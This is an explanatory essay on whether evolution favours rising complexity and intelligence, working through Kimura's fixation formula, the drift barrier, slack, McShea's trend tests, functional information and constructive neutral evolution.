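# Does evolution favour ever-greater intelligence? Selection, drift and slack in the growth of complexity

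## What do selection, drift, slack, complexity and intelligence mean in this dispute?

Living things range from bacteria, single cells with a few thousand genes each, to animals with trillions of cells and a brain that can plan ahead. Biologists agree that all descend from simple ancestors, but disagree about why some lineages became complex, and about whether the few that also became intelligent did so because evolution tends to favour intelligence.

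One answer is natural selection, which is change in a population because heritable differences affect survival or reproduction. On this account, complicated organs exist because they helped the animals that had them, and intelligence is an especially strong case because it helps almost anywhere. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, contrasts intelligence with a claw, which suits an animal to one way of life, and predicts that smarter agents will win out in the long run.

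The rival answer is that much complexity did not begin as an improvement. In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, the geneticist Lynch (2007) objected that most biologists explain nearly every feature of life as an adaptation, and argued that many features of genomes are hard to explain without mutation and chance. In *Studies On Slack*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander discusses the related idea that some useful things evolve only where competition weakens.

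Both camps accept that selection and luck play a role. They disagree about how much each explains, which is partly a question of arithmetic.

### Mutation, selection and drift

A mutation is a heritable change in DNA that starts in one individual. It then either dies out or spreads to every member of the population, which geneticists call fixation. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage or disadvantage the mutation gives its carrier. If carriers leave on average 1% more offspring than everyone else, s is 0.01, and if they leave 1% fewer, s is −0.01.

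Chance also affects which animals breed. An animal with slightly better eyesight may drown before it breeds, while its neighbour with worse eyesight may raise a large family. Genetic drift is change in how common a variant is through chance alone. It is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that the share of heads tends to be further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

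The relevant size here is the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually well below the headcount, because some individuals never breed, others leave very many young, and years of low numbers have a lasting effect. A population that numbers 1,000 for nine generations and 10 for one drifts about as much as a steady population of 92. Humans number some eight billion, but *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (Palazzo and Kejiou, 2022) gives their effective size as about 10,000.

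### The chance that a new mutation takes over

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how selection and drift combine. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated the spread of a mutation as a random walk with a bias. The simplest version concerns a haploid population, one whose members carry a single copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Suppose it has N members and an effective size that is also N, and let x be the fraction of members that carry the mutation. Over one generation selection changes x by s·x(1 − x) on average, and drift scatters the result around that average with a variance of x(1 − x)/N. The term x(1 − x) appears in both, so the balance between bias and noise stays the same however common the mutation becomes. Twice the bias divided by the variance is always 2Ns. Kimura's general solution then gives the chance of eventual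 fixation, for a mutation that starts at a fraction p of the population, as

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A brand-new mutation has one carrier, so p is 1/N and the expression becomes

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura wrote out the formula for diploids, organisms such as humans that have two copies of each gene. Its denominator contains 4Ns instead of 2Ns. He noted that the general derivation also covers haploids.

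The first case is a neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness. For very small y, e^(−y) is close to 1 − y, so as s shrinks towards zero, the top of the fraction approaches 2s, the bottom approaches 2Ns, and the whole fraction approaches 1/N. The lecture text *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) derives the same result with hardly any algebra. In the far future, every member of the population will have inherited this gene from one individual alive today. If the variants are all equally fit, each individual has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor.

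If the mutation has a 1% advantage in a large population, the bottom of the fraction is practically 1 and the top is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 0.0198. The mutation therefore has about a 2% chance of taking over, which matches an older rule from the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that the chance is roughly 2s. The other 98% of the time, this clearly useful mutation disappears, usually while only a handful of individuals carry it. Once enough individuals carry it, as Kimura remarked, selection will almost certainly spread it through the whole population.

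The 2% depends on how one models reproduction. It comes from the Wright–Fisher model, in which a new generation replaces the entire population at once. In the Moran model, one individual dies and one is born at a time, and the chance is only about s. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) derives a formula that interpolates between the two results. They differ because the models assume different amounts of random variation in family size. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance as 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so a species in which a few lucky parents produce most of the young loses more of its good mutations. None of this changes the argument much. *Diffusion approximations in population genetics and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2021) checks the formula against as many as a hundred million simulated histories and reports an alternative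 that is only slightly more accurate.

### When drift outweighs selection

To see where selection loses its grip, compare a mutation's chance of fixation with the 1/N that a neutral mutation would have. For small s the ratio of the two is

2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

The ratio depends only on the product Ns. When Ns is close to zero, the ratio is about 1 + Ns, so a mutation with an Ns of 0.1 does about 10% better than a neutral one, and one with an Ns of −0.1 does about 10% worse. Whether such a mutation helps or harms has almost no effect on its fate. This is why, as a rule of thumb, drift dominates when the size of s, ignoring its sign, is well below 1/N.

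The table below applies the full formula to an advantage and a disadvantage of 0.1%.

| Population size (N) | Neutral mutation | 0.1% advantage | 0.1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.10% | 0.90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.20% | about 4 in a trillion |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.20% | effectively zero |

Selection's effect grows quickly with population size, but there is no sharp threshold at s = 1/N. In the second row, where s equals 1/N, the helpful mutation already has more than twice the neutral chance of becoming fixed, and the harmful one has about a third of it. Slightly helpful and slightly harmful mutations have nearly the same chance in a population of 100, but the harmful one almost never becomes fixed in a population of 10,000.

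Palazzo and Kejiou state the condition as |s| < 1/Ne and call the limit the drift barrier, a term they take from Lynch. With a human effective population size of 10,000, the barrier is one in ten thousand. A mutation that reduces the number of children its human carriers have by one in a hundred thousand is therefore effectively neutral. Selection would reliably remove the same mutation from a species with an effective population size of ten million.

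The formula also assumes that s stays fixed while the mutation spreads, which isn't always true. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 76 units long, whose fitness depended on how closely they folded into a target shape. They counted a mutation as harmful if its s was below −1/N when it arose. Of the initially harmful mutations that reached fixation, more than half had become helpful by then because a later mutation in the same molecule changed their effect. These cases were rare, since only about one mutation in 100,000 reached fixation at all. Still, they show that a harmful mutation can sometimes become helpful under ordinary selection, provided new mutations arrive fast enough.

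### What the neutral theory claims, and what it leaves to selection

In 1966 researchers began to measure variation in proteins and found far more than they expected. Casillas and Barbadilla (2017) report in *Molecular Population Genetics* that 43% of the fruit-fly genes in such surveys came in more than one form. Proteins also differed greatly between species. Kimura argued in 1968 that if selection had driven every change, it would have required more deaths than a species could bear. He concluded that most of the changes must be neutral.

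His neutral theory of molecular evolution concerns most changes in DNA and proteins, not every one. Strongly harmful mutations vanish quickly, while helpful ones are rare and spread fast when they succeed. The theory therefore holds that neutral mutations make up most of the variation within a species at any moment and most of the differences that build up between species. The expected rate of neutral change follows from the 1/N result. If μ neutral mutations arise per individual in each generation, the population produces Nμ of them, each with a 1/N chance of fixation, so on average μ become fixed per generation. Population size cancels out, so neutral change should accumulate at the mutation rate whether the population is large or small.

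Sequencing later gave good support to one part of the theory in particular, that DNA changes fastest where changes matter least, as in pseudogenes, which are broken copies of genes. Biologists now use the same logic when they argue that a stretch of protein must be important because it hardly differs between species. They infer that purifying selection, which removes harmful changes, has preserved it.

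Tomoko Ohta, Kimura's colleague, extended the theory to mutations with small effects, most of them slightly harmful. In her nearly neutral theory, population size affects the rate at which mutations become fixed, because the same mutation can lie below the drift barrier in one species and above it in another. Species with small effective populations should accumulate more mutations that are slightly harmful.

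Biologists still dispute how much of molecular evolution these theories explain. In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018), Kern and Hahn argued that adaptive variation is ubiquitous within and between species and that genome-scale data rule out the neutral theory as a universal account. Palazzo and Kejiou defend the theory's core. They grant that a neutral variant can become fixed because it lies near a beneficial one in the DNA, but point out that the variant itself is still neutral, and that a lot of this hitchhiking lowers the effective population size, which further weakens selection. The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because Kern and Hahn address how widespread the effects of adaptation are, while Palazzo and Kejiou address what most mutations do by themselves.

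Kimura and Ohta developed theories about molecular changes, the overwhelming majority of which can be neutral even if the few exceptions produce adaptations. Neither of them claimed that drift built the eye. Frozen Evolution's *Theory of neutral evolution*, an online text, states that drift fixes far more traits than selection does, but that only selection produces adaptive structures. The fixation formula shows why this is at least roughly right for something like an eye. In a population of a million, a mutation that sharpens vision and brings a 1% advantage has to arise about fifty times, on average, before one copy takes over. Without the advantage, it would have to arise about a million times. Drift would also fix mutations that blur the image as readily as those that sharpen it, and there are many more ways to blur an image, so the long run of improvements needed to build an eye requires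 selection.

It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to structures smaller than the eye. Palazzo and Kejiou concede that the influence of neutral evolution on visible traits is poorly understood. Inside cells, a part may be intricate without being obviously good at anything, so the case for selection has to be made separately for each part.

### Complexity, functional complexity and intelligence

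The word "complexity" causes much of the confusion in this dispute. Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) complain in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* that it has many untested definitions and that biologists often rank organisms by intuition. Here, complexity means the number and variety of parts and interactions in an organism, whether or not they are useful. Functional complexity is the portion that contributes to survival or reproduction.

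A working system can have more parts than its job requires, so a complex feature is not necessarily more functional than a simple one. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, note that people often assume it is. Blood clotting, for example, depends on a long chain of interacting proteins. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* observes that each interaction makes sense on its own terms, although a much smaller design would apparently have sufficed.

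Genome size measures how much DNA a lineage has accumulated and kept, and is a poor guide to how much its members can do. The onion genome is about five times the size of the human one, so the onion is the more complex organism if complexity is measured by amount of DNA. But nobody has found five times as many useful instructions in it, and onions do not think. Even in the human genome, Palazzo and Kejiou put the share under selection at less than 10%.

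Some writers would restrict the debate to useful complexity. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025) recommends focusing on teleonomic complexity, roughly the complexity of an organism's purposeful organisation. It argues that this is what biologists meant when they said that evolution increases complexity. That may well be right about the history, but a definition that admits only useful parts excludes the cases on which Lynch's side relies, so both terms are needed.

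Intelligence is narrower still, and here means the capacity to solve varied and new problems by learning, prediction and planning. Brain size is the usual, imperfect stand-in, because fossils preserve skulls but not behaviour. The essay that sets intelligence against the claw instead defines intelligence as fitness across many niches, which makes it true almost by definition that selection favours it. The claim is worth testing only if we can identify intelligence without first checking what survived. Ants, which a reader raised in reply to the essay, are very successful because they fit their surroundings closely, and a definition based on success would tend to count them as highly intelligent.

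### Slack, and two things that resemble it

Slack is room to survive while less than maximally fit. Alexander introduces it with an imaginary planet whose animals can evolve an eye only in three parts. No part is useful until an animal has all three, and each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food. Under strict competition, the first part always disappears. He then lists circumstances that would let it persist: a disaster that leaves empty land and plenty to eat, a dead whale that sinks to the sea floor and lets any animal nearby have thousands of descendants, or isolation on small islands, where a gene can spread by pure chance. He adds that any of these will do, so long as the pressure is low.

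This may not matter for a story about why eyes need time to evolve, but it matters a good deal for explaining real organisms, because his list groups together processes that alter different terms in the fixation formula and leave different traces.

If the eye part has no effect on fitness, it is a neutral mutation (s = 0) and no slack is involved. Parts like this accumulate at the rate at which mutation supplies them, regardless of population size or food supply.

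On the small island, the part is still harmful. If needing 1% more food means 1% fewer offspring, s is −0.01 there as everywhere else, but selection is too weak to overcome drift. In a population of 20, the harmful part has about a 4% chance of fixation, against 5% for a neutral one. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about 4 in a hundred billion. Selection on the island is just as ineffective against every other slightly harmful mutation, so the animals should accumulate small defects of all kinds along with their promising eye parts. They will also lose most of the slightly helpful mutations. This happens because selection is weak in a small population, not because resources are abundant. The whale is also an example of stronger drift, although it looks like a gift of resources. If proximity alone decides which animal has thousands of descendants, luck has a larger effect on family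 size, which lowers the effective population size and strengthens drift.

A real surplus changes s itself. Where food is so abundant that needing 1% more of it does not reduce the number of offspring, selection against that need disappears, even in a population of a billion. Surplus food does not remove other kinds of harm, such as that from a mutation that makes a protein toxic. Nor does it necessarily end competition. On newly empty land every animal may survive, but if those with the eye part breed 1% more slowly, their share of the population still shrinks with each generation. Competition is relaxed only when the less fit leave nearly as many descendants as the fit. This can happen without any surplus, for example when a rival or predator has gone and the trait that used to determine which animals did best no longer makes a difference. Slack from surplus resources and slack from relaxed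 competition therefore need separate evidence, and anyone who invokes slack should specify which kind they mean.

### Three questions in place of one

"Does evolution favour ever-greater intelligence?" bundles together questions that can have different answers.

Mutation creates every new part, by copying genes, inserting DNA or altering existing DNA. The dispute is over whether a new part could spread only if it helped the first organisms that had it, or whether it could also spread by drift or under slack.

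Selection can be indispensable for keeping a part even when it played no role in the part's origin. Brunet (2021) examines cases in which complexity arose neutrally and purifying selection then maintained it. If a biologist deletes a component and the cell dies, the experiment shows that selection preserves the component today, but not whether the ancestors who first acquired it were any better off. Arguments about complexity often treat evidence that a part is needed now as evidence that it was beneficial when it first appeared.

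Explaining why lineages gain parts does not explain why some become more intelligent. A genome can grow for a hundred million years without the organisms that carry it getting better at learning, and an animal can become a better learner through modest changes to its existing brain. Brains also use a lot of energy, so a larger brain, unlike a stretch of idle DNA, is unlikely to fall below the drift barrier, where selection is too weak to overcome drift. Selection is therefore the likely explanation for intelligence, even if drift turns out to explain much of the excess DNA in genomes. But selection will also act against intelligence wherever its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

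## Has life become more complex, and would that show that selection favours complexity?

Nobody in this dispute denies that the most complex organisms alive today have far more parts than anything that lived three billion years ago. Biologists have often made the stronger assumption that complexity rises as a matter of course. The American evolutionary biologist Daniel McShea (1996) described a near consensus on this point, running from Lamarck and Darwin to his own contemporaries. He had already complained in 1991 that hardly anybody had checked whether it was true, and according to *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* few have checked since. *Complexity and technological evolution* lists some of his guesses about why people feel so sure. They may be thinking of a few spectacular cases, or they may assume that modern things are complex and then judge older things simpler merely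 because they look different.

"Life has become more complex" could refer to the most complex organism, the average one or the simplest. The maximum has clearly risen, while the minimum has hardly moved, since bacteria still flourish. The average has presumably risen too, though nobody has a good scale for comparing organisms as different as whales and bacteria. But the maximum and the average would both have risen even if no lineage had any tendency to become more complex.

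### A random walk with a floor

In 1972 the biologist John Maynard Smith gave what he called the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity (quoted in *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness*, 2026). The first organisms had to be simple, because natural selection cannot build anything until there are organisms for it to act on. Life therefore began close to the minimum complexity for a living thing, and at first it could only become more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later made the argument famous, calling the minimum a "left wall" that no lineage can pass.

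To see how much this explains, suppose that many lineages start at the floor and each takes 100 steps. Each step is one unit up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at the floor can only step up. After n steps the average distance from the floor is close to √(2n/π), or about 8 for 100 steps. (If a downward step at the floor leaves the lineage where it is, the average is about 7.5.) Nearly a quarter of the lineages end within two units of the floor, and 38% within four. About 6% end 20 or more units up, and the highest of a thousand lineages will usually be more than 30 units up. Someone who saw only the average and the highest lineage would probably conclude that something was pushing lineages upward.

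Now suppose that a lineage above the floor has a 60% chance of going up at each step. After 100 steps the average is about 22, and fewer than 7% of lineages are within four steps of the floor. The gap between the two cases widens with time, because a biased walk climbs in proportion to the number of steps and an unbiased one only in proportion to its square root. Over billions of years, even a slight bias shared by every lineage should have left no lineages near the floor, but bacteria are still there. This is decent evidence against a universal upward tendency, though some groups, such as animals, could still have one.

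Biologists call the unbiased case a passive trend. Increases and decreases in complexity are equally likely, but lineages spread away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, change within lineages is biased upward. Neither term identifies a cause. Selection could cause every step of a passive trend if it favoured an extra limb in one lineage and the loss of an eye in another, and the gains and losses balanced. A driven trend could arise without selection, for instance if mutation added parts more often than it removed them. So even a well-established upward bias would be only part of the case that selection favours complexity.

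### Tests for an upward bias

McShea proposed ways to tell driven trends from passive ones. The simplest is to check whether minimum complexity rises along with the average. It should do so in a driven trend, because even the least complex lineages are becoming more complex.

The ancestor–descendant test compares related species and counts how often the descendant is more complex than its ancestor. In a passive trend, increases and decreases should be about equally common. Lineages near the minimum complexity would bias the count towards increases, because they can't become much simpler. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* repeats McShea's advice to use only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above average in complexity.

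The subclade test deals with the floor differently, by examining a smaller branch of the family tree that lies far above it. A passive trend gives the whole group a lopsided distribution, with most species near the floor and a long tail of complex ones. If the floor alone causes this shape, complexity within the smaller branch should be distributed roughly symmetrically. If the branch has the same long upper tail, the cause of that tail also operates far from the floor, and the trend is probably driven.

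Average complexity can also rise even if no single lineage tends to become more complex, because groups that happen to be complex may split into more species, or die out less often, than simple ones. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) call this clade sorting in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*.

### Backbones, shells and limbs

McShea tried the ancestor–descendant comparison on backbones. He told Discover, in *Onward and Upward?*, that he did not know how to measure the complexity of a whole organism, so he chose one structure and treated it as more complex the more its vertebrae differed from each other. He measured six dimensions of each vertebra in squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins, and compared ancestors with descendants about 30 million years apart. Most pairs showed no significant change, and decreases elsewhere offset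 the few increases.

George Boyajian and Tim Lutz got the same answer from ammonoids, extinct relatives of the nautilus. The internal walls of an ammonoid's shell left winding lines, called sutures, where they met the outer shell. Sutures had been a standard textbook example of growing complexity. Boyajian and Lutz measured how convoluted the sutures were in 615 genera. The most intricate belonged to later ammonoids, but a descendant was as likely to be simpler than its ancestor as more complex, the pattern expected of a passive trend.

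Genera with complex sutures also lasted no longer than the rest, which suggests that the complexity gave them no advantage. This evidence is weaker, because a genus can die out for reasons that have little to do with how well its members competed with each other.

Li and colleagues studied a far larger sample, 1,136 living mammal species, and their results are less clear-cut. They counted the vertebrae in the neck, chest and lower back, and scored a spine as more complex when it had more vertebrae spread more evenly across these regions. The southern long-nosed armadillo has 7, 9 and 5 vertebrae in the three regions and scores 0.97 for evenness. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has more vertebrae, but 23 of its 32 are in the chest, so it scores only 0.69.

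On these measures, increases significantly outnumbered decreases across the family tree and were larger on average. But in the subclade test, lopsidedness within groups, the sign of a driven trend, accounted for only about 25% to 32% of the total lopsidedness. The rest came from differences between groups in their averages and spread. Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive with a driven component. One reason for caution about the count of increases is that they estimated the complexity of ancestors from living species instead of measuring fossils. Such estimates are in effect weighted averages of the living species, so an estimated ancestor can never be simpler than the simplest living mammal.

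Li and colleagues measured something different from McShea, so their work does not correct his. Whales have some of the most complex trunks on Li and colleagues' scale, because many species have nearly equal numbers of chest and lower-back vertebrae. Yet as whales adapted to the water, their individual vertebrae became simpler in shape and more alike, which McShea's method would score as a loss of complexity. The question of whether the whale's backbone became more complex may have no answer until someone specifies the measure.

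The best evidence for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, shrimps and barnacles. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much the limbs along an animal's body differed from one another. Treethinkers' *Complexity in Crustaceans* (2009) explains that the study followed several lineages from the Cambrian period, roughly half a billion years ago, to the present. The number of limb types and the differences between them rose in most of these lineages. Adamowicz and colleagues called the result a "probably driven trend", and Li and colleagues cite it as the only earlier support for one.

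Parallel increases are impressive because each lineage is roughly an independent trial, but how much they prove depends on where the lineages started. If the earliest crustaceans had nearly identical limbs, they were close to the minimum possible complexity, and unbiased random change would also have made most lineages more complex at first. The scarcity of reversals is harder to explain that way. The press release, as carried in Terra Daily's *First Rule Of Evolution Suggests That Life Is Destined To Become More Complex*, noted that hardly any crustaceans had become simpler and that most of the exceptions were parasites or lived in remote places such as isolated marine caves. It suggested that competition might be driving the increase in the rest. The exceptions fit that idea, but the pattern in limbs is not enough to establish what caused it. In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity: is this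 the first rule of evolution*, Adamowicz cautioned that the result concerns animals with bodies made of repeated units, and pointed out that bacteria are very simple and among the most successful living things.

### Lineages that became simpler

Parasites are the standard counterexample to the idea that life generally becomes more complex. Tapeworms have lost their digestive system and many of the senses that their flatworm ancestors had. Some parasitic barnacles live inside other crustaceans and, as adults, have almost no trace of segments or limbs. *The evolution of universal adaptations of life* mentions a salmon parasite that has lost the entire genome of its mitochondria, the compartments that supply most complex cells with energy. *Beyond the Second Law* says that for every complex multicellular organism, a dozen species have become simpler and parasitic, though "a dozen" is probably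 better read as "a great many" than as a count.

Organisms that aren't parasites can lose complexity too. The ancestors of animals lost many of the chemical pathways for making amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so humans must get several of them from food. Life cycles can also become simpler. Where an adult is unlikely to survive until next year, selection can favour putting all its reproductive effort into a single breeding season, and *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* notes that species can make this switch quite quickly.

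Bacterial genomes can shrink for at least two reasons. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, point out that selection can favour a short genome when resources are scarce or fast copying is an advantage. But a bacterium that lives inside a host may also lose genes without benefiting from the loss. If the host supplies an amino acid, mutations that break or delete the bacterium's own genes for making it become neutral, so drift can fix them. A change in genome size therefore does not prove that selection favoured either simplicity or complexity.

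These cases also show the weakness in an argument for an upward bias, which *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* quotes from a 1976 paper by Saunders and Ho. If an organism's design is already about as good as small changes can make it, removing a part will make it worse, since otherwise the best design would not have included that part. Adding a part will usually make it worse too, but might make it better, so selection should accept more additions than removals. The argument works as long as the organism's way of life stays the same. But once a worm moves into another animal's intestine, where it is surrounded by digested food, its own gut may no longer be worth maintaining, and losing it may be an improvement.

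### Parts that diversify when no force acts

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later argued that complexity tends to rise even without selection. According to their zero-force evolutionary law, diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, though selection or other forces may strengthen or oppose this tendency. They reason that things that start out alike become less alike as heritable changes accumulate.

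If two identical vertebrae each change in length at random by one unit up or down, 50 times, the difference between them is the sum of 100 random steps. The size of that difference cannot fall below zero, so this is the walk with a floor again, and the vertebrae end up about 8 units apart on average. Identical parts are at the floor, so almost any change makes them less alike.

With more parts, the tendency persists even after the parts have become different from one another. If the vertebrae in a column of 20 all change in this way, the expected variance in their lengths rises by the same amount at every step, however varied the column already is. A biologist who applied the ancestor–descendant test to such columns would find more increases in variance than decreases, and might well credit selection even though it played no part. Crustacean limbs are also repeated parts that began more alike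 than they are now, so their trend could count as driven under McShea's tests and still owe much of its direction to the zero-force tendency.

The law is hard to test, however, because its defenders can always attribute a missing trend to an opposing force. The backbones McShea studied showed no trend over 30 million years. Selection may plausibly have kept the vertebrae similar because they have to work together, but this explanation needs its own evidence.

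A more basic objection is that a collection of differing parts need not do anything useful. McShea's definition of complexity doesn't require it to. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* explains that he uses "complexity" only for the number, differentiation and irregular arrangement of parts, and "organization" for the way a system is structured to perform a function. If vertebrae vary at random until neighbouring ones no longer fit together, the backbone has become more complex in his sense but works less well. The zero-force law may explain where some of the raw variety comes from, but it does not explain functional complexity such as that of a brain.

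### A proposed law of functional information

Wong and colleagues think that selection has a direction, and that scientists should recognise this as a law of nature. Their law applies to any system in which many components interact, some process keeps producing new arrangements of them, and some arrangements tend to outlast others because of what they do. They count living things, minerals and the chemical elements made in stars as examples. They propose that the functional information of such a system will increase when selection for a function acts on many different arrangements of its components.

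Functional information is a quantity that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003, as Quanta Magazine recounts. To calculate it, choose a function and a level of performance, and find the fraction F of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. The functional information, in bits, is

I = −log₂ F

An RNA molecule ten units long has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, because each unit can be one of four kinds. If 1,024 of those sequences can speed up some chemical reaction tenfold, the fraction F is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only 32 can speed it up a hundredfold, a population that evolves one of them has reached 15 bits. The maximum is 20 bits, for a level of performance that only one sequence reaches.

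The molecule in this example still has ten units after it improves, so functional information can rise without any new parts. Wong and colleagues accept that a genome can also gain functional information for the function under selection while it shrinks and loses some other functions. The tapeworm is therefore not a counterexample to their law. But if a stripped-down parasite and a growing brain can both satisfy the law, it does not predict that organisms will become more complex in the ordinary sense, let alone more intelligent.

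The law is also nearly true by definition. If selection favours molecules that perform better, the survivors perform better, and fewer possible molecules could perform as well. The uncertainty is whether selection will overcome mutation and drift in a particular population, and the law contains no term for either.

Michael Lynch, who had criticised adaptive explanations of complexity in 2007, made a similar complaint, among others, in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025). He accused Wong and colleagues, along with the proponents of assembly theory, a separate attempt to measure how much selection an object's construction required, of ignoring a century of evolutionary theory. He also accused them of assuming that natural selection relentlessly pursues complexity, and saw no evidence for that assumption and plenty against it. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes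 the details at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, build proteins with more elaborate machinery than bacteria do, but they are no faster or more accurate at it, and they grow more slowly. Lynch thinks the extra complexity of such cells is an unavoidable result of weaker selection in lineages with a lot of genetic drift. He adds that only a small number of lineages have become more complex in this way. Coyne agrees with most of this but objects to "small number", since most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

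The protein-making example is Lynch's strongest, because it separates complexity from performance in a case where biologists can measure both. He is less fair to his opponents. Wong and colleagues explicitly allow for losses and do not claim that every organism grows more complex. Lynch also objects that they give no useful definition of function or information. They do give a formula, but they concede that nobody can currently apply it to most complex evolving systems, because that would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs. The test they offer is on Saturn's moon Titan, where they speculate that selection for storing hydrogen may have produced graphene, a form of carbon. A spacecraft could look for graphene there, but finding it would be little help in judging whether animals tend to become more complex.

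The year before, the ecologist Meredith Root-Bernstein had made a related criticism of Wong and colleagues' law in a letter, *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* (2024), pointing to how common simple life remains. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) agreed that bacteria are extraordinarily successful, but argued that they look simple partly because biologists view each cell in isolation. Most bacteria live in communities that share nutrients and divide up tasks. That is a reasonable point about how bacteria live now, but it does not show that their communities have become more complex over time. Wong and colleagues also argued that the functional information of the biosphere as a whole has clearly increased since life began. It very probably has, but it would also have increased if lineages had spread out from a simple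 beginning, each adapting to its own surroundings and losing complexity as often as gaining it.

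## How can complexity build up without making an organism fitter?

*Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes sleeping sickness, has genes that would produce useless proteins if the cell didn't correct their RNA copies. It does this by inserting and deleting single units at more than 3,000 places, using 70 proteins and over 1,000 small guide RNAs. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025) point out in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* that this editing only restores the RNA to what it was before the genes became faulty.

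Related species that don't edit their RNA make equivalent proteins, but the parasite can't do without the editing. McShea and Brandon's zero-force law might explain why parts come to differ from each other, but not why an organism comes to depend on parts its ancestors managed without.

In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus proposed a general process, which he called constructive neutral evolution, in which parts become indispensable without having made the organism fitter when they arose. His proposal drew on an earlier account of RNA editing by Covello and Gray.

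### How a spare part becomes indispensable

A protein, B, may have its own job but also happen to have a shape that lets it stick to another protein, A. At first this makes no difference to the cell. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, calls a feature like this an excess capacity, meaning the organism could lose it without becoming less fit. Accidental contacts of this kind are probably common because cells are crowded. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit cite estimates that as many as 20% of the interactions between human proteins have no effect on fitness.

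Now a mutation distorts A. Without B, A would stop working and selection would remove the mutation. But B is already attached and happens to hold A in its working shape, so the cell does as well as before. The mutation is therefore neutral, and like any other neutral mutation it usually disappears but has a small chance of fixation. If it does become fixed, every member of the population needs B to stick to A. A later mutation that stops B from sticking would once have been harmless, but now it disables A, so purifying selection removes it.

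The cell now depends on an additional interaction but works no better than it did at the start. The steps need only be effectively neutral. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that a slightly harmful step can also spread if drift outweighs selection against it.

In this account the remedy exists before the defect, whereas in the more familiar one something breaks and selection then favours a repair. The bread mould *Neurospora* has introns, stretches of RNA that a cell must cut out before it can use the message, and some of them can't be cut out without a protein called CYT-18. In some species CYT-18 attaches to introns even though it plays no part in removing them, which suggests that the protein's ability to bind introns may have come before any need for it. If the defective introns had come first and the protein had evolved to compensate, a harmful defect would have had to spread, which is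 unlikely, and the population would have had to survive until a remedy turned up.

### Two genes where one would do

Gene duplication is the simplest case. Suppose a gene does two jobs, A and B, perhaps in two tissues. A copying error gives one individual a second copy of the gene. By luck, the duplicate spreads to the whole population, so each job now has a backup.

| Stage | Copy 1 does | Copy 2 does | Losses that do no harm |
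|---|---|---|---|
| After duplication | A and B | A and B | Either job, or all of either copy |
| After copy 1 loses A | B | A and B | B from either copy, or all of copy 1 |
| After copy 2 loses B | B | A | None |

By the last row, the organism needs two genes to do what one used to do. A biologist who found these two specialised genes today might well conclude that the original gene duplicated because specialisation was useful.

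This outcome is far from certain. Suppose that three kinds of mutation are equally common in each copy: one destroys job A, one destroys job B and one destroys the whole copy. Just after duplication, four of the six possible mutations remove a single job. If copy 1 loses A, three of the possible next mutations are harmless. Two of them leave copy 1 doing neither job, and only the loss of B from copy 2 makes both copies necessary. The chance of ending up with two necessary genes is therefore 4/6 × 1/3, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases the organism returns to one working gene. If mutations that destroy a whole copy are ten times as common as those that destroy a particular job, the chance falls to about 1.4%.

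But a failed duplication leaves the organism where it began, and another can occur later. Once two copies have divided the original gene's work between them, neither is easily lost, so even a low success rate will add genes over a long enough time.

The calculation leaves out any loss of fitness from the extra copy. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues point out that a duplicate can be harmful because it changes how much protein the cell makes. In a large population, even slight harm would usually stop it from spreading. They list the loss of fitness from excess capacities among the theory's open questions. This seems to me the most important one, because a spare part has to survive for some time before anything depends on it.

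### Why the process rarely runs backwards

The organism could go back to needing a single gene only if one copy regained exactly the function it lost. Few mutations can restore a lost function, while many can damage the gene further. Stoltzfus compares the problem to the power cords behind a desk, which tangle without anyone intending it. Only one arrangement is fully untangled and a vast number are tangled, so almost any rearrangement of the devices tangles the cords further.

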